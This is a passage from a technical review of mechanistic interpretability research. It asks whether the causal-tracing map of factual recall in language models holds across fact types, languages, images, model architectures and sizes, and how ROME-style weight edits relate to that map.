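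These peaks may not show the recall of a stored judgement. When the model processes "Soil", it has not yet reached "absorbs oil", so the state there can't contain the verdict. At most, it contains properties of soil that the model uses at later tokens. The model has processed the whole statement only when it reaches the object, where the peak is deeper. The extra training may also have created the mechanism that the traces show. Researchers could test this by training a model to judge encyclopedic statements in the same format ("The Space Needle is in Seattle") and comparing the maps.

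A model can also get many true-or-false questions right by chance. Suppose that each answer is either recalled or a random guess. If the model is right 77% of the time, it recalls 54% of the answers and guesses another 23% correctly, so 30% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Before the training, about 95% would have been lucky guesses. The chaotic early traces are therefore no evidence that commonsense knowledge lacks a specific location in the model.

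### Facts that change with time

To recall a fact that changes over time, a model needs both a subject and a date. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) damaged the two separately in *PRISM Edit*, whose editing method is unrelated to Saynova and colleagues' PRISM datasets. They traced 500 facts that the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets right, taken from a collection about people's employers, official positions, sports teams and the like.

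With noise in the subject, the MLP modules in layers 4 to 8 had strong effects at the last subject token. Restoring the MLP output at layer 4 raised the probability of the right answer by 55 percentage points. Attention then carried the information to the end of the prompt at around layer 16. These results match the original finding in token position and module type. The MLP site is about as deep as the early site in GPT-J (layers 3 to 8 of 28) but shallower than the one in GPT-2 XL.

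When the noise was in the date, the MLP effect at the subject almost vanished. Attention carried information about the date directly to the last token, with an effect of 36 points at layer 10, several layers before the subject's information arrived. The date also took effect earlier than the subject in GPT-J. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model looks up the subject without regard to the date and later uses the date to choose among the answers.

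Their second piece of evidence is that the state at the last subject token hardly changed when they changed the date. In layers 4 to 8, the cosine similarity between the two versions was at least 0.97, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This is only informative for prompts that put the date first, because a later date couldn't affect the subject's state at all. A similarity of 0.97 also leaves room for a real difference. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

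$$\|u-v\| = \sqrt{2(1-0.97)} \approx 0.24,$$

so they can still differ by about a quarter of their length. Later attention heads could well read the date from that difference.

Other results suggest that they sometimes do. In Niwa and colleagues' experiments, part of the year's influence passed through the subject's tokens, and this part was larger for political and other positions than for sports teams. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) went further, concluding from causal tracing in Llama 2 that the model treats the subject and the year as one unit, such as "Lionel Messi in 1999". Their tracing is weaker evidence because it consists of example maps, and because the largest effects came from restoring the subject and year together. Niwa and colleagues measured the two paths separately, and their results make it unlikely that either extreme is right for every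 relation.

Huang and colleagues also tested which layers the model needs, in a copy of Llama 3 that they had edited to give both a current and a historical answer. Blocking the date's route in layers 2 to 8 cut the share of facts for which both answers were correct from 74% to 23%. Blocking it in layers 9 to 15, where tracing had found the strongest effect of the date, did not lower that share. So a peak in a trace can be several layers after the point where the model needs the information.

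In their main experiment, Park and colleagues used a gradient-based method to estimate which connections matter for each fact, and looked for attention heads that appeared in almost every circuit for changing facts but in none for unchanging ones. They found two such heads in Llama-2-7B and one each in Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-3-mini. The heads also appeared, more weakly, when the prompt gave the year indirectly ("In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens"). The researchers then set these heads' outputs to zero and measured the probability of the right answer relative to the answers for other years.

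| Model | Changing facts, seven categories | Changing facts, without the worst-hit category | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 30.8% → 28.4% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 16.6% → 14.9% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 29.1% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The third column (calculated from their results by category) shows that the effect is uneven. In Phi-3-mini, almost all of the drop comes from countries' defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. In Llama 2, about half comes from the highest-grossing films. These heads help with dates, but the models keep most of their ability to answer without them. Most of the MLP modules in the circuits were the same for changing and unchanging facts, which fits Huang and colleagues' view that the date adds a step to ordinary recall.

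### The chemical elements

The periodic table is a useful test because each element has several related properties. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied 50 elements in Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. They prompted the models for each property in 11 wordings and trained linear probes to predict its value from the state at the last token of the prompt. The probes predicted the values well from the middle layers onwards.

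Probes could also predict a property that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In the early and middle layers, they predicted an element's group (its column in the periodic table) as accurately from prompts about atomic number as from prompts about the group itself. In later layers, their accuracy on the atomic number prompts fell. This looks like the lookup that Meng and colleagues proposed, which retrieves many properties of a subject together before later layers select among them.

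However, with only 50 elements and states of several thousand numbers, a linear probe can learn to recognize each element and assign it the right group. If the same elements appeared in both the training and test prompts with different wording, as may have happened, the probe could have predicted magnesium's group just by recognizing magnesium.

An intervention gives better evidence that the model uses such information. Lei and Cooper arranged the elements on a spiral, with height representing atomic number and angle representing group, and fitted a linear map between the spiral and the model's states. For each element, they calculated a state from its place on the spiral and the states of the other elements, and inserted it at the last token in layer 20 of the 80-layer model. With the best spirals, more than 70% of the model's answers were within two of the correct atomic number. Shuffling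 the atomic numbers or the angles made the results much worse.

So the model can use a state with this structure a quarter of the way through its layers. But the experiment replaced whole states at the end of the prompt and did not separate MLP modules from attention. It therefore can't show whether facts about elements share the early site with other facts, even in the weakest sense of replication.

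### Memorized phrases

Some completions don't require a fact about a subject. After "From Wikipedia, the free", a model only has to continue a phrase it has seen many times. An informal comparison of about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL suggests that the information needed to complete such phrases reaches the last token at earlier layers than the information needed for facts. When noise was added to the first part of the phrase, this information moved to the last token at around layers 7 to 13 for strings such as the digits of pi, layers 15 to 22 for stock phrases in English, and layers 25 to 35 for facts such as the capital of Wales.

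The memorized prompts were also shorter and easier for the model, and the experiment restored only whole states, so the comparison can't show whether MLP modules matter less for recitation. It is still a reason to keep quotations and slogans out of a sample of facts, because mixing them in would make it harder to identify the depth at which information leaves the subject.

### Other languages

Translating the prompt comes closest to changing it while keeping the knowledge the same. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, traced ParaRel facts in English and in translations into up to ten other languages, including Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Arabic. For each model, they left out languages in which it recalled too few facts, such as Japanese for two of the three models. They added noise, restored about an eighth of the layers at a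 time, and measured the change in the correct answer's logit.

| Model | MLP effect at the last subject token | Strong effects near the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, 9 billion parameters | yes, in the early layers | attention and MLP |
| mT5-xl, 3.7 billion | yes, in all encoder layers | attention and MLP |
| XGLM, 7.5 billion | no, not even in English | attention and MLP |

Within each model, the maps were very similar across languages, which is good evidence that language matters less than the choice of model. The similarity also suggests that the number of tokens in a name matters little, since the same name can split into more tokens in one script than in another. EuroLLM passes the tests of token position and module type, and roughly passes the test of depth. In mT5, a separate encoder processes the prompt before a decoder generates the answer. The effect covers the whole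 encoder, so a comparison of depth is not very informative. XGLM fails every version of the test at the early site.

Language made more difference at the end of the prompt. Fierro and colleagues looked for the layers at which a module's output ranked the right answer above all other words. For English, most of these outputs came from attention in EuroLLM and XGLM, as in GPT-2 XL. For most other languages, MLP modules often produced them without attention having extracted the answer earlier.

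They then tested which parts of the computation depend on the language by copying the state at the last token of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. Suppose the English prompt is "France's capital is" and the Spanish one asks for the capital of Germany. If the copied state comes from the right layers, the model answers "Berlin" in its English spelling. It has combined the English prompt's request for a capital with a subject, Germany, that it processed in Spanish, which suggests that the subject's state is largely independent of language.

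In EuroLLM and XGLM, the last token receives the relation before the language of the answer. If its state is copied from a slightly lower layer of an English prompt asking for a capital into a Spanish prompt asking for the official language of France, the model often answers "París". The answer follows the relation in the English prompt but is still in Spanish. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same depth. These results support a shared lookup at the subject, at least in EuroLLM, followed by an extraction step that varies with the language.

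### Facts about things in pictures

If the prompt contains a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", the model has to recognize the building before it can recall the city. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied this in LLaVA-7B, which combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns each picture into 576 tokens. Adding noise to all of them did too much damage for restoring a few layers to recover the answer. Basu and colleagues therefore kept the picture unchanged and changed the words, for example from "this building" to "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the picture.

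One study compared LLaVA with Vicuna-7B, a text-only model with the same underlying language model, on picture and text versions of the same questions. The MLP effects were strongest in layers 1 to 4 of LLaVA and layers 4 to 7 of Vicuna. Restoring a single layer produced an effect in LLaVA, while Vicuna required a window of at least five layers. When a question about a picture had a second condition, such as a film's year of release, the effects extended into LLaVA's middle layers.

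This replicates the role of MLP modules, and the position is comparable if "this building" counts as the subject. Basu and colleagues conclude that models that process pictures retrieve facts from earlier layers, but the difference is small because both ranges lie in the first quarter of a 32-layer network. A five-layer window centred on layer 5 also includes layers 3 and 4, so the two measurements partly overlap.

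The way they damaged the prompt could also explain the result. Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" changes whether the model needs the picture at all. The lowest layers still contain much information about the words, so restoring those layers may just turn the question back into one about the picture. The fact about the Space Needle could then come from higher layers. A fairer comparison would keep "this building" in both versions and put either a picture or the sentence "This is the Space Needle" before it. Researchers could then damage the picture's tokens or the name, by swapping in another building, without changing the question.

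### Facts that the prompt contradicts

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied how models either recall a stored fact or copy a contrary statement from the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with "Apple" from memory or "Google" by copying. The important components are attention heads that act at the end of the prompt, so the study doesn't test the early site. But two attempts to reproduce the work show how much such findings can depend on subject area and wording.

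Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed most of the original results in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They first had to rebuild the datasets, because GPT-2 small's top answer was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts it was supposed to answer correctly. On the rebuilt set, the model gave the true answer to 5% of the contradictory prompts, and to 46% when they multiplied two attention heads' attention to the false answer by five.

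Dotsinski and colleagues then used an automatic classifier to sort the original GPT-2 prompts by subject area. More than half were about vehicles or computers and electronics. With the two heads strengthened, true answers outnumbered false ones only in those areas and in telecommunications, probably because many product names contain the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". Questions about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's language usually don't contain the answer.

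*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this leak. The answer was part of the subject in 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small and 29% of those for Pythia-6.9B. With the two heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject contained it and 23% of the time when it didn't. The leak probably doesn't affect the original causal-tracing map, because Saynova and colleagues found no such overlap in the 1,209 facts they audited.

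Campregher and colleagues also replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one. When they strengthened the heads, GPT-2 small's share of right answers fell below 70%. Strengthening them should have made little difference if they worked only against falsehoods, so the heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied answer is true.

Subject area still had an effect that the leak may not explain. When Campregher and colleagues compared equal samples of 124 prompts in GPT-2 small, the heads' contributions changed much more with the type of answer than with the type of subject. In Pythia-6.9B, one head favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its average contribution over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. This fits the additive view of recall, in which heads specialize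 in classes of answers. However, all these answers come from CounterFact, which is mostly about places, languages, organizations and people.

### The same facts in a different prompt

Dotsinski and colleagues also changed the form of the prompt. After the false statement about the iPhone, they asked "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence. GPT-2 small then gave the true answer to 49.8% of the prompts, up from 5%, with no change to its heads. The two sets of prompts contain somewhat different facts, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason. Changing the wording alone had about as much effect as strengthening the two heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22% when they either switched off the head that most favoured the false answer or strengthened the two that most favoured the true one.

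Even a harmless context can make a fact harder to recall. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) asked models for 1,742 facts both directly and through short stories. In one story, an invented person travels to a country on business and needs to know which official language to use on a form. Across nine models and five languages, the stories generally lowered accuracy. The loss was large for capitals, headquarters and native languages but small for continents. Using common real names instead of invented ones made no consistent difference.

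They measured only accuracy, so they can't tell whether the model looks the fact up elsewhere or fails to use what it finds. The result still matters for tracing because researchers discard facts that a model gets wrong, so a longer prompt would leave them with a different sample, probably with more continents and fewer capitals. To see whether a date, a story or a picture changes the map, they would have to trace only facts that the model gets right in both forms of the prompt. For dates, they could also add a year to a fact that doesn't change, as in "In 2010, the Eiffel Tower was in the city of". Any change in the map would then come from the date's presence in the prompt, since the answer is the same in every year.

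### Numbers, medicine and law

Researchers have only partly tested whether the map holds for numerical facts. Park and colleagues built circuits for the values of Roman numerals and the number of sides of a shape, and found that these circuits mostly contain the same MLP modules as their other circuits. They did not trace these facts by token position. Their questions about national output and inflation are even less informative, because the models gave the right figure a probability of about 10%, and random guessing among eleven yearly figures would give 9%. Lei and Cooper's work on atomic numbers shows that numerical values are readable at the end of the prompt, but it does not show where the model looks them up.

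None of these experiments tests medical or legal facts separately. Dotsinski and colleagues' analysis includes "Law and Government" as a subject area, but its prompts express ordinary CounterFact relations rather than legal rules. Many medical and legal facts would also be hard to trace with the usual methods, because causal tracing normally scores a single token, while a drug's side effects form a list and the conditions for a valid contract take a sentence or more. Researchers could start with facts that fit the format, such as a drug's class or the country that passed a law, and compare them with encyclopedic facts in the same model and with the same wording.

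## Whether the map holds across model families and sizes

Fierro and colleagues got different results across their three multilingual models. EuroLLM had an MLP effect at the early site, but XGLM had none, even for English prompts. With so few models, it is hard to tell which is the exception. Other researchers have traced larger groups of models on much the same facts, and tested models whose design differs from GPT's in more basic ways.

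### GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models

Choe and colleagues tested 17 models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to two with 14 billion. Five are GPT models, three are Meta's LLaMA 3 models and five are Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the other four by training existing Qwen and LLaMA models on text from its reasoning model R1. In all, eight of the 17 descend from Qwen. The tests used 100 CounterFact facts that the models completed correctly.

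For the first test, Choe and colleagues used ordinary causal tracing. At the last subject token, the GPT and LLaMA models mostly repeated the original map, with strong effects from early MLP modules. In the Qwen models, attention in the first few layers had strong effects too. To measure how concentrated the effects were, they used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

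$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L\sum_i x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the effect at layer $i$ and $L$ is the number of layers. It is 0 if every layer has the same effect and close to 1 if a single layer has all of it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attention effect was highly concentrated, with its peak in the fourth layer.

The second test, the severing test, froze only the layers where one module's effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared.

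| Model | Effect lost, attention frozen | Effect lost, MLP modules frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Attention had looked important in the two Qwen-based models, but freezing it made almost no difference. Choe and colleagues attribute this to routes that bypass a frozen attention module but not a frozen MLP module. They put more trust in their third test, a knockout that set a module's output to zero in five neighbouring layers. Knocking out early attention in the Qwen-based models sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top predictions. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, knocking out early MLP modules had this effect.

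Alternative paths may well exist, but they don't explain the whole table. If they hid the role of attention in Qwen, they should hide it in LLaMA too, and the two models lost similar shares when attention was frozen. The MLP column also counts against the idea that Qwen's attention weights supply the facts on their own, since most of the benefit of a clean state still passed through the MLP modules. Meng and colleagues found the same combination in GPT-J and took it as a sign that early attention joins the pieces of the subject's name.

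Choe and colleagues checked a similar idea by repeating the first test with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token, so there were no name tokens to join. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its early attention effect, so joining name tokens can't fully explain it. When a one-token subject opens the prompt, attention at that position can draw only on the subject itself. The experiment doesn't show whether attention is adding facts from its own weights or converting the name into a form that the MLP modules can use.

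The number of layers doesn't explain the difference either. Meng and colleagues had suggested that early attention might matter more in models with few layers, but GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and no clear attention effect at the subject, while Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and a strong one. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these separated the Qwen models from the rest. For example, LLaMA-3.1-8B has wider MLP modules than Qwen2.5-14B, and LLaMA-3.2-1B has the same type of attention as the Qwen models.

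Some models differ from others in their family. GPT-2 Large had a strong early attention effect, unlike the smaller and larger versions of GPT-2. LLaMA-3.2-3B had no clear attention effect in the first test, yet blocking its early attention did the most damage in the knockout. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were made from, although the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version gave inconsistent knockout results. The cause of the Qwen pattern was therefore probably present before DeepSeek's additional training, and that training didn't remove it. The eight Qwen-based models thus don't count as eight independent confirmations of the pattern.

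### Whether the results on Qwen conflict

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* seems to contradict this account. It reports that traces of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and two models that fill in masked words all showed an MLP site in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. Qwen also had an early attention effect, which the paper calls secondary.

The two studies differ more in emphasis than in what they observed. Choe and colleagues' main claim is that attention contributes more than the MLP modules in Qwen models, but their fuller results describe both as contributing in the early layers, and the MLP modules have a much larger role than attention in their severing test. The remaining disagreement is over which effect is bigger, which the studies measured differently. Choe and colleagues averaged raw probabilities over 100 facts. The other study averaged the fraction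 restored, drew its facts from the 1,209 that Meng and colleagues had collected, and did no attention knockout. On this evidence, Qwen2.5 has the early MLP site, but attention is stronger there than in the original map.

Qwen may also be less unusual than it looks. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports early effects from both MLP modules and attention, spread across the subject's tokens, in every text-only model it tested. It also tested models that accept pictures as well as text. When a picture showed the subject, LLaVA models had only the late site, although the language models inside them had both. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites for pictures too. A model with an early site therefore can't necessarily use it for every type of input. Basu and colleagues found early MLP effects in LLaVA, but they corrupted the wording of the question rather than the picture.

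### A model without attention

A much bigger change of design is to remove attention altogether. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied Mamba-2.8b, a model from 2023 that has neither attention nor MLP modules. It reads the text token by token and carries a running summary forward. Each layer is a single block with two paths. One path combines the current token with the summary, which does the job of attention, and produces a vector $s_i$. The other is a gate that depends only on the state at the current token and produces $g_i$. The block multiplies the two entry by entry and applies a final matrix:

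$$o_i = W_o\,(s_i \otimes g_i).$$

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested 400 facts from the Hernandez set by swapping the subject for another (Pelé for Michael Jordan, for example) and then restoring states. Restoring whole states or block outputs had strong effects in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token and in the later layers at the end of the prompt. The summary path mattered only at the late site, as attention does in GPT models.

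However, they found no equivalent of the MLP modules. The gate had very weak effects at both the early and late sites, though somewhat stronger ones at the early site. In the severing test, all the paths mattered at the early site. Freezing the block's output did the most damage at both sites, which is unsurprising because everything the block computes passes through $W_o$. The Mamba results therefore replicate the findings on token position and, roughly, on depth, but not the division of labour between two types of module.

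For comparison, they traced Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. Its MLP outputs had effects at the early site but not at the late one. This result is useful beyond the comparison because Zhang and Nanda had found that the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL hardly stood out when they swapped subjects instead of adding noise.

The differences between relations were also similar in Mamba and Pythia. A linear map from the subject to the answer was more than 50% faithful for 10 of the 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers, so whatever makes those relations harder to decode isn't specific to transformers.

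Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early site arises because the models read from left to right. Such a model can't recognize "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan", so the end of the name is the first point where it can look up the subject. Any model trained this way might therefore learn to do the lookup there. They expect the same of future designs that read from left to right.

### Models that read in both directions

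Masked diffusion models allow a test of this idea. They learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so every token of a name can draw on the whole name, and the last one has no obvious advantage. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studied two of these models and still found the strongest effects at the last subject token in both. LLaDA is the fairer test because it was trained from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the pattern.

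LLaDA's early site is much weaker than Llama-3-8B's. For the facts each model was most confident about, restoring the early MLP modules recovered 31% of the lost probability at the peak in LLaDA, compared with 86% in Llama. LLaDA was less confident overall, so the researchers also compared facts that the two models gave similar probabilities. LLaDA's peak was still only 18–57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. They conclude that diffusion models have the early site in the same place but spread recall over more layers and positions.

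Reading direction therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the concentration at the end of the name. Results from a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, support this. It began as GPT-2 Medium, which reads from left to right and has its peak at the last subject token. After conversion to a diffusion model, the peak was at the first subject token. In two other diffusion models, LLaDA-1.5 and DiffuLLaMA, the peak was at the last subject token, but LLaDA-1.5 adds little independent evidence because it is a further-trained version of LLaDA.

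### Models that route tokens to experts

Lu and colleagues varied the amount of noise on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer model that, like many recent models, uses a router to pick a few experts for each token. They also traced Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers that uses 2 of 8 experts in each. They restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their results are evidence about the late site but not the early one.

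For each model, Lu and colleagues used 128 CounterFact facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested that choice on 128 others. They again scored the effects by the right answer's lead in logits over a false one. To restore a single expert $e$, they added the difference between its contributions in the clean and noisy runs:

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noisy}).$$

They then compared the chosen expert with others that the router had picked in the same layer for the same prompt.

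| Result on the new facts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 44 | 19 |
| Effect of restoring the whole layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Effect of restoring the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert compared with other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, a single expert supplied about half of the layer's effect. When Lu and colleagues inserted this expert's contribution to a different fact, the right answer's lead fell slightly, so the effect depends on the fact. But restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's first choice.

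Mixtral had no comparable expert. Together, the two experts the router picked did better than other pairs from the same layer, by 0.30 on average, but the chosen expert on its own did worse than other active experts. Layer 19 did not stand out either, since layer 21 did slightly better on the new facts. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 small experts may allow narrower roles than Mixtral's 8 large ones. The models also differ in their training, their tokens and the facts that passed the filter, so comparing only these two can't establish why their results differ.

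The results by relation suggest that the Qwen3 expert is more a specialist in places than a general store of facts. Its average effect was above 0.8 for people's citizenship and places of work, the locations of headquarters, and the country or administrative region in which something lies, but close to zero for genres and athletes' playing positions. However, each average covers only five to nine facts, and the effect for continents was a modest 0.29. A sample with fewer geographical relations might have pointed to a different expert.

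Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts without adding noise. They asked a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and the larger GLM-4.5-Air the same difficult questions in up to 42 languages. The models often answered a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For each question, the researchers found the experts that the router used more in the languages with correct answers, excluded those used for many questions, and switched off up to 25 of the rest at once.

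GLM-4.5-Air lost 48% of the answers it had previously got right when the experts identified for each question were switched off. It lost 7% when the experts switched off were those identified for a different question, and 5% when they were chosen at random. For Qwen3 the figures were 36%, 7% and 4%. These experts clearly matter for particular facts, but the models often still answered correctly without them. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 18% of the questions.

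The experts were spread quite evenly over the layers, unlike a narrow early site, but the method would have had difficulty finding such a site. Bandarkar and colleagues left out roughly the first and last six layers, and they averaged each expert's use over every token of the question and answer, so the results don't show which token positions matter. Their search also excluded layer 44 of Qwen3, where Lu and colleagues found their expert. The method works only for facts that a model knows in some languages and not in others, and these are probably less firmly stored than facts like the capital of France.

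### Larger models know a different mix of facts

Choe and colleagues' results show no steady trend with size. The Qwen2.5 models had early effects from both module types at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the exceptions among the GPT and LLaMA models were mid-sized. But the filter for correct answers complicates comparisons between sizes because it keeps a different mix of facts for a larger model.

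In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) mainly studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, but they first tested 31 models on 2,146 ordinary prompts covering six relations. Accuracy on the ordinary prompts rose with model size, from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion in the Pythia series, and from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion in the Qwen3 base models.

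The increase varied widely across relations. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters correctly recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages. No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model with up to 2.8 billion parameters, correctly named the author of any book. A sample of correct answers from a small model therefore contains capitals but no authors, while a sample from a large model can contain both.

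This can change the average map even if nothing changes inside any relation. Suppose that relation $r$ has $n_r$ facts, that the model gets a share $a_r$ of them right, and that restoring the early site has an average effect of $E_r$. The average over all the correct answers is

$$M = \frac{\sum_r n_r\, a_r\, E_r}{\sum_r n_r\, a_r}.$$

Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts include 218 about capitals and 500 about authors. If the early site's effect were 0.30 for capitals and 0.10 for authors in every model (both figures are invented), its average over correctly answered prompts would still depend on the model. The average would be 0.30 for a small model that answered 85% of the capital prompts and none of the author prompts correctly. It would be 0.19 for a large model that answered 95% of the capital prompts and half of the author prompts correctly. The effect would seem to shrink by more than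 a third as the model grew, although recall of each relation worked the same way in both models.

CounterFact has no book authors, so the shift there is probably smaller, but the mix of facts still varies between models. Lu and colleagues applied the same filters to the same shuffled list of CounterFact facts and kept 256 for each model. Mixtral's sample had 26 facts about native languages and Qwen3's had 16. Some of that difference arises because the filters required single-token answers and the models split words into tokens differently.

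Keeping only the facts that every model gets right is a poor remedy if the comparison includes GPT-2 Small, because many of its right answers may be guesses. Reporting each relation separately would be better, since researchers could then compare results for capitals across all model sizes. They could not do this for authors, because the small models provide no results to compare.

The late stages of recall seem to vary less. Fouilhé and colleagues decoded the state at the last token into vocabulary at each layer, using prompts where a false statement about a capital competed with the true answer. In all the model families, a clear preference for either answer emerged only in the second half of the network. This fits a late site in the upper layers but only weakly supports the map as a whole, because the model has to produce an answer at that token whether or not the map is right.

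### The largest models tested

GPT-NeoX, released in 2022 with 20 billion parameters, appears to be the largest model with a published trace of MLP effects at the early site. Mixtral is larger, at about 47 billion parameters, but Lu and colleagues traced it only at the end of the prompt. Lei and Cooper studied a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they inserted whole states, a method that can't separate the effects of MLP modules from those of attention. The largest model in which researchers have tried to localize facts is GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. They used a different method, switching off experts.

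It is unknown whether the strongest current models have an early MLP site, because their developers keep the weights private and outside researchers can't restore or block anything inside them. Even if researchers had access, causal tracing, the usual experiment, might not suit these models. It assumes that the model answers straight after the prompt and that the subject's name appears once. A model that reasons in writing first may repeat the name several times before it answers, and it could recall the fact at any of these repetitions.

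## Whether successful edits confirm or refute the map

If the MLP modules at the early site hold a fact, changing the weights of one of them should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this, and the edits worked. Hase and colleagues then found that edits also worked in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. It is therefore unclear how much a successful edit reveals about where a model stores a fact.

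### How ROME changes a fact

ROME rewrites the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ (here just $W$) of a single MLP module, treating it as a key-value memory. Suppose the aim is to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris. Meng and colleagues run the model on the name after 50 short random texts and average the neuron activity at the last subject token. This gives the key, $k_*$. They then search for a value, $v_*$, that makes "Paris" likely when the module outputs it at that token. The search also penalizes changes to the way the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a tower. Finally, they change the matrix so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$ and other keys return nearly what they did before:

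$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys commonly occur in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, the intended output. For another subject with key $k'$, the output shifts by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k'$, so an edit can also change the output for subjects with similar keys. If $C$ were the identity matrix, $k_*$ were $(1, 0)$ and $k'$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$, the other subject would receive 60% of the change.

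This algebra does not require the old matrix to contain the old fact. The formula subtracts $Wk_*$, whatever its value, and puts $v_*$ in its place. The search has already found a $v_*$ that later layers turn into "Paris".

### Why the edits looked like confirmation

An edit meant to place one landmark in Paris might work for only one wording of the prompt, or it might place every landmark there. Meng and colleagues tested for both faults on CounterFact. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one for nearly every original prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same, the right answer was the more likely one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also changed nearly every answer, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's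 field to medicine, the model's output credited him with the first vaccine, while the field it gave for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, next to the MLP peak that tracing had found at layer 17. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

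That comparison of two averages shows that the layers with the largest average tracing effects are also good layers to edit on average. It doesn't show that a fact with an unusually early or late trace is best edited in a correspondingly early or late layer.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts in GPT-J and edited each one separately at nine of its 28 layers. They measured success by how far an edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

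$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and how easily it could be edited there was −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing finds the place to edit, the correlation should be positive.

They also used regression to see what predicts the rewrite score. The edit layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and both together for 94.8%. So once the layer is known, the tracing effect for a particular fact barely improves the prediction.

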